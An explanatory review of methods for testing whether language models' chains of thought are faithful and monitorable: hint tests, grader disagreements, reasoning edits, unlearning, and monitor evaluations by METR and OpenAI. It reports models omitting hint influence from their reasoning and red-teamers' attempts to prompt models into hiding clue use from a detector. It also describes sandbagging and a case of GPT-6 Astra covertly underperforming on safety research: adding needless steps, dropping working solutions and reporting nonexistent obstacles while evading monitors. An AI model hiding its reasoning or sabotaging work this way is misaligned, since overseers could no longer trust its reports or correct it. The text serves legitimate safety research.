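Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the chains of thought referred to the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, but it may simply be that a short answer to a multiple-choice question normally leaves out most of what the model considered. Whatever the cause, a member of staff who reads only the assistant's replies would miss most of the acknowledgements.

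### Three graders, three scores

The 69.7% figure depends on the grader. In his classifier study, Young had three graders score the same 10,276 cases. The first, a program that searched the reasoning for 38 text patterns such as "the professor suggested", scored the reasoning as faithful in 74.4% of cases. The second ran the same search, then sent the cases without a match to a panel of three LLM judges, which decided by majority vote. It scored 82.6% as faithful. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 69.7% as faithful.

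| Model | Phrase search | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 93.2% | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.5% | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 67.6% | 75.1% | 62.8% |
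| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 70.9% | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1% | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |

The models' ranking also changed with the grader. Qwen3.5-27B was the most faithful model according to the search plus panel but came seventh according to Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With only 12 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.90. In *Lie to Me*, Young describes the rankings as stable across graders, which is hard to reconcile with these changes.

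Most of the disagreement came from the social hints. For sycophancy, the search plus panel gave a score of 97.3% and Sonnet gave 53.9%. The search plus panel accepted 883 cases that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted only two that the search plus panel rejected. Cohen's κ was 0.06, so the two agreed barely more often than expected by chance. For the grader hint, the scores were 80.6% and 77.7% respectively, with a κ of 0.42.

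A typical disputed case reads roughly, "The professor suggested B, and after careful analysis of the chemistry, I also arrive at B." The phrase search counted this as an acknowledgement because it needs only a mention. Sonnet did not, because it was looking for dependence on the suggestion and read this as an independent analysis that happened to agree.

With the search plus panel, a case could pass by meeting either of the two standards, which is why this grader gave the highest overall score. Its judges also had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint, but they saw only cases in which the search had found no mention of it. They read only the first 4,000 characters of each chain of thought, roughly 1,000 tokens. OLMo-3.1-32B typically wrote more than three times as much, so the panel may have missed later acknowledgements.

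The pattern reversed for metadata hints, where the search plus panel gave 60.4% and Sonnet gave 69.9%. Sonnet counted indirect references, such as a remark that an option fits "the expected format", which contain none of the search phrases.

Young considers both standards defensible, and for some purposes they are. A mention is enough if the hospital only wants to know that a consultant's opinion was in the prompt, but not if it wants to know why the assistant chose the allergy clinic. When the professor's hint really did change the model's answer, "I also arrive at B" is a false account, so Sonnet's verdict of unfaithful is correct. But Sonnet can reach that verdict by treating the model's claim to have worked independently as true, when the change of answer shows it is false.

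An evaluation can record both whether the reasoning mentions the hint and whether it relies on it, so that readers can calculate either score. The judge in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) sorts each chain of thought into one of three groups: it never mentions the hint, it mentions the hint without relying on it, or it uses the hint as a reason in at least one step. Reasoning that mentions the hint but rejects it goes in the second group.

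Young recommends using at least two graders, publishing their full instructions and reporting the range of scores. Grading all 10,276 cases with Sonnet cost him only $48.99. He had no human verdicts to compare with the graders' verdicts, however, so he can't say which grader was the most accurate. His phrase-search scores for the five hint types also contain an error. They average about 82% when weighted by the number of cases, but he reports 74.4% overall, and his scores for the 12 models support that lower figure.

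Differences between graders help explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study but either 74.8% or 94.8% in Young's. Young also used more explicit hints and possibly a later version of the model. In a later replication, Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same R1 transcripts with the same instructions. Claude 3 Opus gave a score close to 39%, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave a far higher one. Two scores meant to measure dependence can therefore still differ because different models did the judging.

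### Which switches did the hint cause?

All of these scores depend on the assumption that the hint caused the model to switch its answer. But a model's answers vary from run to run, so some would have switched without the hint. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the 198 GPQA questions twice with no hint. The model got 52 wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. In a test whose hints pointed to the right answers, these 16 would have looked like switches caused by the hints, and the model's reasoning would have seemed unfaithful for not mentioning them.

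Chen and colleagues corrected for chance by assuming that a random switch is equally likely to land on any option. METR points out that a model often rules out one or two options and then guesses among the rest, so it lands on those more often than the correction accounts for.

Hints that point to wrong answers reduce chance switches to the hinted answer but don't eliminate them. Young's data allow a rough estimate of how many remain. His sixth hint had no text and only moved the suggested option to first place, and 186 of 5,976 runs switched to it. If chance produced that many switches for every type of hint, it would account for 29% of the consistency cases but only 6% of the unethical ones. Leaving out 186 cases where the reasoning didn't mention the hint would raise the consistency score from 35.5% to about 50%, which would still be the lowest of the five, but by a smaller margin.

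Repeating each question many times gives a better estimate. Suppose the hospital asks its referral question 100 times without the consultant's remark and 100 times with it, and the assistant picks the allergy clinic 30 times and then 60 times. Even if 30 of the 60 would have happened anyway, the other 30 must be due to the remark. In general, if the hinted answer's rate rises from $p_0$ to $p_1$,

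$$\text{share of hinted answers due to the hint} \geq \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Here the share is at least half. It could be higher, because the remark may also have determined the answer in some runs where the model would have chosen the allergy clinic without it.

The calculation doesn't identify which runs those are. If the reasoning mentions the consultant in 30 of the 60 runs, the hospital can't call any of the other 30 unfaithful, because they could be exactly the runs where the model would have given the same answer without the remark. If the reasoning mentions the consultant in only ten, the model followed the remark without disclosing it in at least 20 runs, but nobody can identify any of them with certainty. OpenAI builds this share into g-mean², its score for how well a monitor can detect what a model did.

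### Selecting on one set of runs and measuring on another

With few runs per question, the rise may be noise. For example, a model might have a 30% chance of giving the hinted answer whether or not it sees the hint. It might then give that answer in seven of 30 runs without the hint and 11 of 30 runs with it. The formula would attribute at least 36% of the hinted answers to the hint, even though the hint had no effect, and the reasoning would score lower for not mentioning it.

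OpenAI originally kept every question on which the hinted answer became more common after the hint was added. Among questions where the hint has no effect, about half pass by chance. Requiring a large rise removes most of these, but it creates a different bias if the same runs are also used to measure the hint's effect. A question with a small real effect passes only when its runs happen to exaggerate that effect, so the hint appears to affect the remaining questions more than it does.

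Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe the fix that OpenAI adopted in April 2026. They run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, then split both sets at random. The first 60% of the runs, 18 of each kind, decide whether the question qualifies. It does if

$$\hat{p}_1 - \hat{p}_0 > 1.96 \times \text{SE}$$

SE is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in the measured rise. The score comes from the remaining 12 runs of each kind, provided they also show a rise. A lucky result in the first group can cause a question to be selected, but it can't inflate the measurement, because the second group wasn't used to select questions.

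This correction changed one of OpenAI's own findings. In a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly at a task, the monitorability score seemed to fall late in a training run, as if the model was learning to hide its sandbagging. Guan and colleagues found that on many of the questions the model wasn't sandbagging, and its wrong answers were often not the ones the hint suggested. Under the new rule, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified from about step 600 of training. OpenAI treats a result based on so few questions as unreliable, so its report no longer shows the apparent fall.

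The price of the stricter rule is data. With 18 runs of each kind, a question on which the hint truly raises an answer from 30% to 60% would qualify only about half the time. Researchers who ran hint tests on three small models derived from DeepSeek-R1 found that few questions were usable:

| Question set | Questions | Average share usable, by model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 90 | 19–24% |
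| GPQA (graduate science) | 445 | 16–17% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 500 | 3–5% |

At a rate of 3%, about 15 of 500 questions qualify, and OpenAI's 10% rule would exclude MATH. The questions that qualify also differ between models, so two models' scores on AIME may come from largely different questions. A more persuasive hint would make more questions usable, but a hint that changes one model's answers may not change another's. Hint tests are therefore better for showing that a model sometimes leaves a hint's influence out of its reasoning than for ranking models by how often they do so.

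### Do newer models still follow hints?

The test can only assess models that sometimes follow the hints. In several 2025 system cards, Anthropic wrote that its newer models rarely did, and that the existing tests were no longer informative. The replication that compared the two Claude judges covered 30 models, and all of them followed some wrong hints. Newer Claude models did so less often than older ones, but far more often than Anthropic had suggested.

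In the same experiments, all 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap came from models that solved the problem on a second attempt. When the researchers dropped every question that a model ever answered correctly without help, the gap fell to 19 points. In a 2025 study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, which Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Testers who use only wrong hints may therefore overestimate how often a model acknowledges the advice it follows in ordinary use, most of which is presumably sound.

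GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely acknowledged doing so. However, the researchers could read only summaries of these models' reasoning, as with the newest Anthropic and Google models, so the scores are hard to compare with those of open models.

### When using the hint takes work

In response to the early hint studies, METR argued that they tested the wrong kind of hint. A model can use "the professor thinks it's A" without writing anything down. But if it has to decode a hint before using it, it may need to work it out in its chain of thought, where some of the decoding should be visible. METR suggests that planning sabotage is more like decoding a difficult hint than like deferring to a professor.

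To make guessing impractical, METR collected 199 hard mathematics problems whose answers are positive integers and, for each model, kept only those that the model failed in all ten attempts. If the model then solved a problem after receiving a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B.

METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. An easy one states the answer outright. A harder one, disguised as a note in a code repository, gives the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin. To measure difficulty, METR showed a model only the clue and told it to answer without reasoning. METR classed a clue as trivial if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 99%, and as requiring a chain of thought if the probability was 1% or less. The three clues METR copied from Anthropic's test were trivial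 for every model.

The models often ignored the clues and tried to solve the problems, so METR wrote a prompt that pushed them to use the clues. It then graded their reasoning by two standards. Strict faithfulness required the model to acknowledge the clue. Relaxed faithfulness also accepted reasoning that showed every major step in working the clue out. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model might falsely claim to have dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. This fails the strict standard because the model doesn't acknowledge the clue, but passes the relaxed one because it shows the calculation.

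Even with hard clues, models were not reliably faithful by the strict standard, though they almost always were by the relaxed one. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue required a chain of thought and found only three that were plausibly unfaithful. Even in those three, the model may have solved the problem without the clue.

METR also tested whether a reader could detect the use of a clue without knowing there was one. The detector, OpenAI's o3, saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly passed 96.2% of those that didn't. It caught about 99% even for trivial clues, which models often failed to acknowledge using. A chain of thought that jumps from failed attempts to a correct answer looks suspicious even if it doesn't mention a clue.

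Expert prompt writers from Gray Swan spent 119 hours looking for instructions that would make models hide their use of the clues, but they failed to defeat the detector. One prompt had the model write like a caveman who feels the answers in trees and stars. The model lied about where its numbers came from but still wrote out the calculations. Other prompts reduced relaxed faithfulness on easy clues but not on hard ones. The strange style of the resulting texts probably made detection easier. METR cautions that training might teach a model to hide its reasoning better than prompting can.

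When METR repeated Anthropic's test, it also found that models left easy hints out of their reasoning, so these results don't overturn the earlier ones. But METR disagrees with the inference that a chain of thought with omissions is useless for monitoring.

The 99% figure is less certain to hold in real use. The detector had to separate runs on problems the model couldn't solve from runs on problems it could, and it may have classified some runs correctly from that difference alone. METR acknowledges that a real monitor would have to compare runs on similar prompts. False alarms would also be a burden if the behaviour were rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, a detector with these error rates would flag about 39 runs to find it.

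*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* also disputes METR's conclusion about difficult reasoning. For simple behaviour, METR itself warns that sycophancy, or letting a job applicant's ethnicity affect a decision, may leave no trace that a monitor could find. The patient's remark that her daughter is a nurse could likewise sway an assistant without any reasoning in a scratchpad. The hospital would do better to send the same question with and without the remark and compare the replies.

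## Altering the reasoning to see whether the answer changes

Testers use hints to find influences on the answer that the reasoning leaves out. To find out whether the answer depends on the reasoning at all, they edit the chain of thought and ask the model to answer from the edited text. If the answer stays the same whatever the text contains, the model probably isn't using the reasoning.

### Four edits

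Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four edits to chains of thought that researchers still use. They suspected that a model might settle on an answer before writing its reasoning, which they call post-hoc reasoning. They also suspected that it might use the extra tokens for computation it doesn't write down, or that its choice of words might carry information people can't read.

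| Edit | What the tester does | Result that counts against faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | Deletes everything after a certain sentence and asks for the answer | The answer is the same as with the full reasoning |
| Inserting a mistake | Replaces one sentence with a wrong version and lets the model continue | The answer doesn't change |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the opening sentences and lets the model continue | Accuracy falls, although the meaning is the same |
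| Filler | Replaces the whole text with dots | Accuracy is higher than with no reasoning at all |

Lanham and colleagues tried the edits on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains of thought averaged only four sentences. Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy, and paraphrasing it barely reduced accuracy, so neither hidden computation nor coded wording seemed to explain why reasoning helped this model. That result may not hold for current reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before they answer.

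The results of the other two edits depended on the task. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, but on three sets of fairly easy science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time.

In one algebra problem, the model's answer depended on its written reasoning. In an imaginary population, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning. The model continued from there, calculated 6%, found that this wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. They describe this as picking the closest option, although 7.2% is slightly closer.

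The meaning of "filler test" has since changed. Zaman and Srivastava replace the whole chain of thought with a single "..." and call the reasoning unfaithful if the answer stays the same. This is almost the same as removing the reasoning entirely, and it no longer tests for hidden computation. A filler score is therefore ambiguous unless the researchers say which version they used.

### What a score of 24% means

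Suppose the hospital's assistant reasons about each referral before choosing one of four clinics. A tester cuts the reasoning off at four points and asks the assistant to choose a clinic each time.

| Share of the reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same clinic as with the full reasoning | 60% | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Different clinic | 40% | 30% | 20% | 5% |

The answer changes in 23.75% of cases on average. Lanham and colleagues call this kind of average the area over the curve. A higher value means that the answer depends more on the reasoning, and the values for their eight tasks ranged from 0.02 to 0.44.

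The first column is the easiest to interpret. The assistant chooses a different clinic on 40% of referrals when it can't reason first, so the reasoning affects at least some of its choices. The last column is less informative than it looks, because if the assistant tends to name its chosen clinic about two-thirds of the way through, cutting the reasoning at 75% leaves the answer in the text.

The average can also hide differences between referrals. Suppose the 60% that match with no reasoning also match at every other cut. All the changes then occur in the remaining 40%, where the answer changes in 100%, 75%, 50% and 12.5% of cases, or 59% on average. The assistant would depend heavily on its reasoning for some referrals and not at all for others, and the hospital would want to know which referrals are in each group.

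These results don't show whether the reasoning accurately describes how the assistant reached its answer. In the 40%, where the answer depends on the written reasoning, a consultant's remark could have shaped that reasoning without being mentioned in it. In the 60%, the assistant may have internally weighed the same symptoms that it then described. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning can affect the answer and still be unfaithful, and that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful.

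### Why an answer might stay the same

A model may not need reasoning to answer an easy question. On the easiest science questions, Lanham and colleagues' model was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning, so editing the reasoning could change almost none of its answers.

Lanham and colleagues found that on seven of eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, reasoning changed the answer less often as models got larger and as the sums got easier. They concluded that larger models reason less faithfully. A simpler interpretation is that larger models need written reasoning less, which is weak evidence about whether the reasoning they do write is accurate.

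Newer results have the same ambiguity. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 100 school maths problems, once with reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the final number. The two answers differed on 54% of problems for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. DeepSeek was right 98% of the time with reasoning, so it must have got nearly all of the differing problems wrong without reasoning. For a model this accurate, the "faithfulness" score mostly measures its error rate without reasoning.

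Mehta also reports that Claude's score jumped from 27% to 89% when it wrote five chains of thought per problem instead of one. But the test gives each chain its own score, so writing more of them shouldn't change the average. Claude's accuracy with five chains was 74.3%, which isn't possible with 100 problems, so some problems seem to be missing. The jump more likely comes from a fault in the data than from a change in how Claude reasons.

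A model may also correct an inserted mistake. Suppose the tester changes "sore joints" to "sore throat" in the assistant's reasoning. The assistant can still see the referral letter, so it writes "the letter actually says joints" and picks the same clinic. A tester who looks only at the choice of clinic would conclude that the assistant ignored the reasoning, even though it read the reasoning closely enough to find the error. The tester can avoid this by reading what the assistant wrote after the mistake and counting corrections separately.

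An answer can also change for reasons unrelated to whether the model relied on the altered reasoning. After inserting a mistake, the tester lets the model rewrite the rest of the reasoning, and it might have reached a different answer even without the mistake. A fair comparison would also restart the model from the same point with the original sentence. Edited text is also unlike anything the model would write. Rows of dots slightly lowered accuracy on two of Lanham and colleagues' tasks, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training. Deleting text from the middle of a chain of thought could affect a model's answer in the same way.

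### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested single steps in 16 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They split each model's reasoning into sentences and asked for the answer again after removing one sentence, then again with only one sentence left. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that lead to the original answer on their own. The researchers combine them as

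$$\text{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

If removing two of six sentences changes the answer, and one of the six is enough by itself, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or 0.28.

They also compared each model's accuracy with and without reasoning, which gave three patterns:

| Pattern | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Necessity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine reasoning | Over 20 points | Over 20% | MiniMax-M2.5 judging whether reviews are positive: +69 points, 37% |
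| Scaffolding | Over 20 points | 20% or less | Kimi-K2.5 on school maths: +94 points, 1% |
| Decoration | 20 points or less | 20% or less | DeepSeek-V3.2 judging reviews: −1 point, 11% |

Most general-purpose models had low necessity, meaning that removing a sentence from their reasoning rarely changed the answer. For Claude Opus 4.6, the answer changed less than 2% of the time on 486 medical questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest necessity, at 74–88% on five of six tasks. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks leads models to use their reasoning steps.

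The test costs only a dollar or two per model and task, and it works on models that outsiders can't inspect. But some of the results are hard to believe. When o4-mini had to judge whether a review was positive or negative, and saw the review with only one sentence of its reasoning, it gave its original answer 1.6% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%. The scoring program probably couldn't read an answer in most of the model's replies. If so, nearly every sentence would have counted as necessary, regardless of how the model reasoned.

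The same problem affects the accuracy comparison. When Basu and Chakraborty asked for an answer without reasoning, MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0–1% on the reviews and Kimi-K2.5 scored 0%. They take this as proof that these models can't do the task without reasoning, and they tried three prompt formats to rule out a formatting problem. But a model guessing at random would get about half the reviews right, far more than either model did. These two models are the table's examples of genuine reasoning and scaffolding.

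The researchers found one such error, in which their program misread Claude's answers on a news-sorting task. Fixing it raised Claude's measured accuracy from 27% to 86% and lowered its necessity from 73% to 3.5%. High necessity with very low accuracy is therefore a warning sign, and some results still show it. For example, Nemotron-Ultra has 73% necessity but only 26% accuracy on the medical questions.

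Low necessity is ambiguous for a different reason. The assistant's reasoning might mention both the rash and the sore joints, either of which could be enough to settle the choice of clinic. Removing the sentence about one would then leave the answer unchanged, so necessity would be zero. Two separate routes to the answer are therefore enough to produce a necessity as low as GPT-5.4's 0.1% on the reviews, although Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy can't explain that figure because it would take 1,000 routes.

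The paper's conclusion about training is also partly circular. xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, so the paper classified Grok-4 as lacking this kind of reinforcement learning based on its behavior, then used Grok-4 as evidence that such training causes the difference.

Mehta's test of DeepSeek-V3.2 on the same set of maths problems provides a limited independent check. Mehta found that reasoning changed 44% of the model's answers, and Basu and Chakraborty found that reasoning raised its accuracy by 55 points. In both studies, reasoning as a whole mattered a great deal. Only Basu and Chakraborty measured single steps, finding a necessity of 3.6%, so that half of the scaffolding pattern still needs a second test.

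### Do the last steps matter?

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured confidence, which can fall even when the answer stays the same. Their starting point is the margin (LD) by which the model's score for the correct answer exceeds its score for the best wrong one. They corrupt one step, delete everything after it, and calculate the share of the margin that disappears:

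$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the result is 75. A negative result means the model became more confident after the corruption. Gemma 2 9B averaged −52.5 on logic puzzles, despite an accuracy of 99%. To keep the edits natural, the researchers discarded any corrupted step that changed the length by more than two tokens or to which the model assigned a far lower probability than the original.

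For each model and task, Ye and colleagues looked for the step where corruption did the most damage. They report that this "reasoning horizon" comes 70–85% of the way through, and that later steps contribute little or even do harm. Their own figures fit this range only loosely:

| Task | Steps | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
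| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| Logic puzzles | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine results fall between 70% and 85%. In two others, the horizon is the last step, so there are no later steps to lose influence. A peak isn't evidence in itself, since any set of scores has a highest value. The design also mixes two effects, because corrupting a step also removes all the later ones. The researchers acknowledge this and note that they tested only small models, with 100 examples per task.

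Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that late steps often have little effect in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They left the text unedited and tracked the probability of each answer after every step, in several families of reasoning models. The models typically moved from temporary guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. The remaining steps did not change the answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. The answer can therefore settle much earlier than Ye and colleagues' range suggests.

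A late reasoning step may be useful even when it doesn't change the answer. Suppose an assistant chooses a clinic for a patient, then rereads the referral letter to check its choice. If it finds no error, its answer stays the same. In the rare case where it had misread the letter, the same check could send the patient to the right clinic, but this would barely affect an average over mostly correct answers.

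### Looking inside the model

Another way to avoid odd-looking text is to edit the model. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, describe an unlearning test that Tutek and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has three stages:

1. The tester splits the chain of thought into steps.
2. For each step, the tester adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes less likely to produce an informative word from that step.
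3. The adjusted model answers the question again.

In the original version, the reasoning counts as faithful if unlearning at least one step changes the answer. Sun and colleagues prefer to measure the share of steps whose unlearning changes the answer, which distinguishes a chain with one influential step from a chain with ten.

Suppose the assistant writes that a rash with sore joints can be a sign of lupus, and chooses the rheumatology clinic. If it switches to the skin clinic after unlearning the link to lupus, that knowledge probably contributed to its choice. This test gets closer to the model's internal process than one that only edits text. But the model could have used the knowledge without ever writing the sentence. The test also covers only what the reasoning mentions, so it can't find unstated influences.

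Unlearning works poorly for mathematics and code. Weakening a model's use of "7" or "+" doesn't remove a specific step in a problem, and may disrupt arithmetic everywhere else. The test therefore leaves out the kind of question where Lanham and colleagues found answers depended most on reasoning.

Circuit tracing follows a model's internal computation. Researchers at Anthropic divided the model's activity into features, each of which responds to something recognisable, and mapped how some features activate others. In 2025, they used this method to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't add 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method it described. One path estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95.

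The example is limited evidence about chains of thought. Claude described its method only after it had answered, when the researchers asked, so the answer couldn't have depended on the description. If a model writes out a long sum first and then copies the result, the written steps may be how it reached the answer.

Researchers have since used *FaithCoT-Bench* to test automated versions of this comparison. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses it to compare a circuit-based method with 11 others. The value of such tests depends on whether the benchmark's labels are right.

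### Checking the metrics against known answers

To test a faithfulness metric, researchers need examples they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. Wang and colleagues point out that no such gold standard exists, because nobody has a complete record of a model's underlying reasoning. Researchers have tried several workarounds.

*FaithCoT-Bench* provides expert labels for chains of thought from four models. For each chain labelled unfaithful, the experts marked the responsible steps and recorded whether the problem was post-hoc reasoning or a spurious chain of steps. These labels help identify reasoning that doesn't support its answer. But the experts couldn't see inside the models, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings applies. A metric that agrees with the experts may only detect reasoning that looks wrong.

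*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) finds a discrepancy in what the benchmark's labels mean, which its researchers reported to the maintainers. They also built their own examples by planting hints, so that each label comes from how they built the example. They conclude that metric-based detection fails where models are wrong, which for the hospital means the referrals where a warning would be most useful. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva also compared metrics with a known ground truth, and they state their conclusion in the title of their 2026 paper, *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness*.

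Zaman and Srivastava used a third approach in an earlier study. They edited models to create pairs of chains of thought, one faithful and one not, and checked whether each metric scored the faithful one higher. In a hypothetical example, a researcher edits a model to give Lyon as the capital of France, then asks it whether the French capital is on the Rhône. If the model now says yes, an explanation that cites Lyon matches the edit, while one that claims Paris is on the Rhône doesn't. This gives a firmer answer than an expert's opinion, but only about the one fact the researcher changed.

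### Does improving one score improve the others?

Sun and colleagues tested whether training a model to do better on one metric raises its scores on the others, as it should if they all measure the same property. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the study is also a chapter of Sun's thesis). For each question, they generated several chains of thought, ranked them by one metric, and trained the model to produce more chains like the top-ranked one. They then measured how the model's scores on the other metrics changed.

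Training on one of Lanham and colleagues' four edits improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. About 36 would improve if the direction of change were random. The gains were also small, averaging 0.013 or 0.020 depending on the training method, on scores that mostly run from −1 to 1.

Unlearning was a more consistent training target. It improved scores on the other metrics in 24 of 30 comparisons on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions, although the second count leaves out one combination of model and training method. Sun and colleagues suggest unlearning as the better target for general improvement, but they note that they measured whether the metrics agree, not whether any of them is valid.

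The clearest conflict was between the inserted-mistake and paraphrasing tests. Training models to react to mistakes worsened their paraphrasing scores in 8 of 12 cases, probably because the answer should change when a mistake is inserted but stay the same when the reasoning is paraphrased. A model that reacts to any edit would do well on the first test and badly on the second.

Inserting a mistake into a model's reasoning and rewording that reasoning without changing its meaning are more informative together than either test alone. Suppose a hospital's assistant changes its choice of clinic on 30% of referrals after an inserted mistake. If it also changes its choice on 25% after a harmless rewording, most of the 30% may be instability. If it changes its choice on only 2% after rewording, the content of its reasoning probably affects where it sends patients.

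## Testing whether a reader of the reasoning can detect what the model did

The hospital needs to know whether someone reading its assistant's output would notice if the assistant stated a dose, adopted a patient's own diagnosis without checking it, or claimed to have booked an appointment that it hadn't. Monitorability tests measure this without requiring a full account of how the assistant reaches decisions. They give a monitor a model's output, ask it a specific question about what the model did, and compare its verdict with an answer the tester already has.

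### Why incomplete reasoning can be enough

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, released by OpenAI in December 2025 and presented at ICML 2026) introduced a broad set of these tests. These cover both harmful behaviour, such as cheating on a task, and harmless behaviour, such as using a particular theorem.

In their note on releasing the tests, Guan and colleagues say they don't measure faithfulness because full faithfulness is hard or impossible to measure and is a stricter requirement than monitoring needs. For example, a model doing a long multiplication might leave the step 2 × 2 = 4 out of its chain of thought. The text is then an incomplete account of the computation, but a monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it.

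The argument works only if the monitor can work out what the reasoning leaves out, so faithfulness still matters for anything the monitor can't. If the hospital's assistant doesn't write that a rash with sore joints can be a sign of lupus, a rheumatology nurse can supply that fact herself. But if a consultant's remark decided the choice of clinic and the assistant doesn't mention it, the nurse can't discover that from her medical knowledge.

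A monitor can also fail when the reasoning is complete. If a model reasons faithfully in French and the monitor doesn't understand French, the monitor will miss things that are in the text. A monitorability score therefore depends on both the model and the monitor.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper by researchers from several AI developers and institutes. They call this kind of monitoring promising but imperfect, warn that it may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

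### Problems that nobody asked the monitor about

A monitor that checks only whether replies state a dose will miss an assistant telling patients to stop taking their tablets. A reader of fully faithful reasoning could find such a fault even if nobody had expected it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) acknowledges that each of its tests covers a single property and that many properties remain untested.

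In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes a report by OpenAI's researchers on a case from late 2026. The researchers had noticed Astra doing poor work on safety research. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

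The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. It completed about 10% of the hidden rubric items on the tasks described as safety research and about 16% on the others. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said there was no evidence that the difference was strategic. He thinks the model may treat the tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing openly.

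A better question might not have helped the monitors, because the reasoning seldom contained the decision they needed to find. People noticed the bad work, and a comparison of matched tasks confirmed it. The hospital could compare matched referrals in the same way, to check whether the assistant does worse on some kinds of patients than on others, without reading any reasoning.

### Three ways to know what the model did

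To score a monitor, testers need to know the right answer without relying on the chain of thought. Guan and colleagues built 13 evaluations, covering 24 task environments, that establish that answer in three ways.

| Kind of test | What the tester sets up | How the tester knows the answer | What the monitor looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The same case with and without an added fact | The model's answers change | Signs that the fact influenced the answer |
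| Process | A problem with only a few known routes to the solution | The model solves it | Signs of one of those routes |
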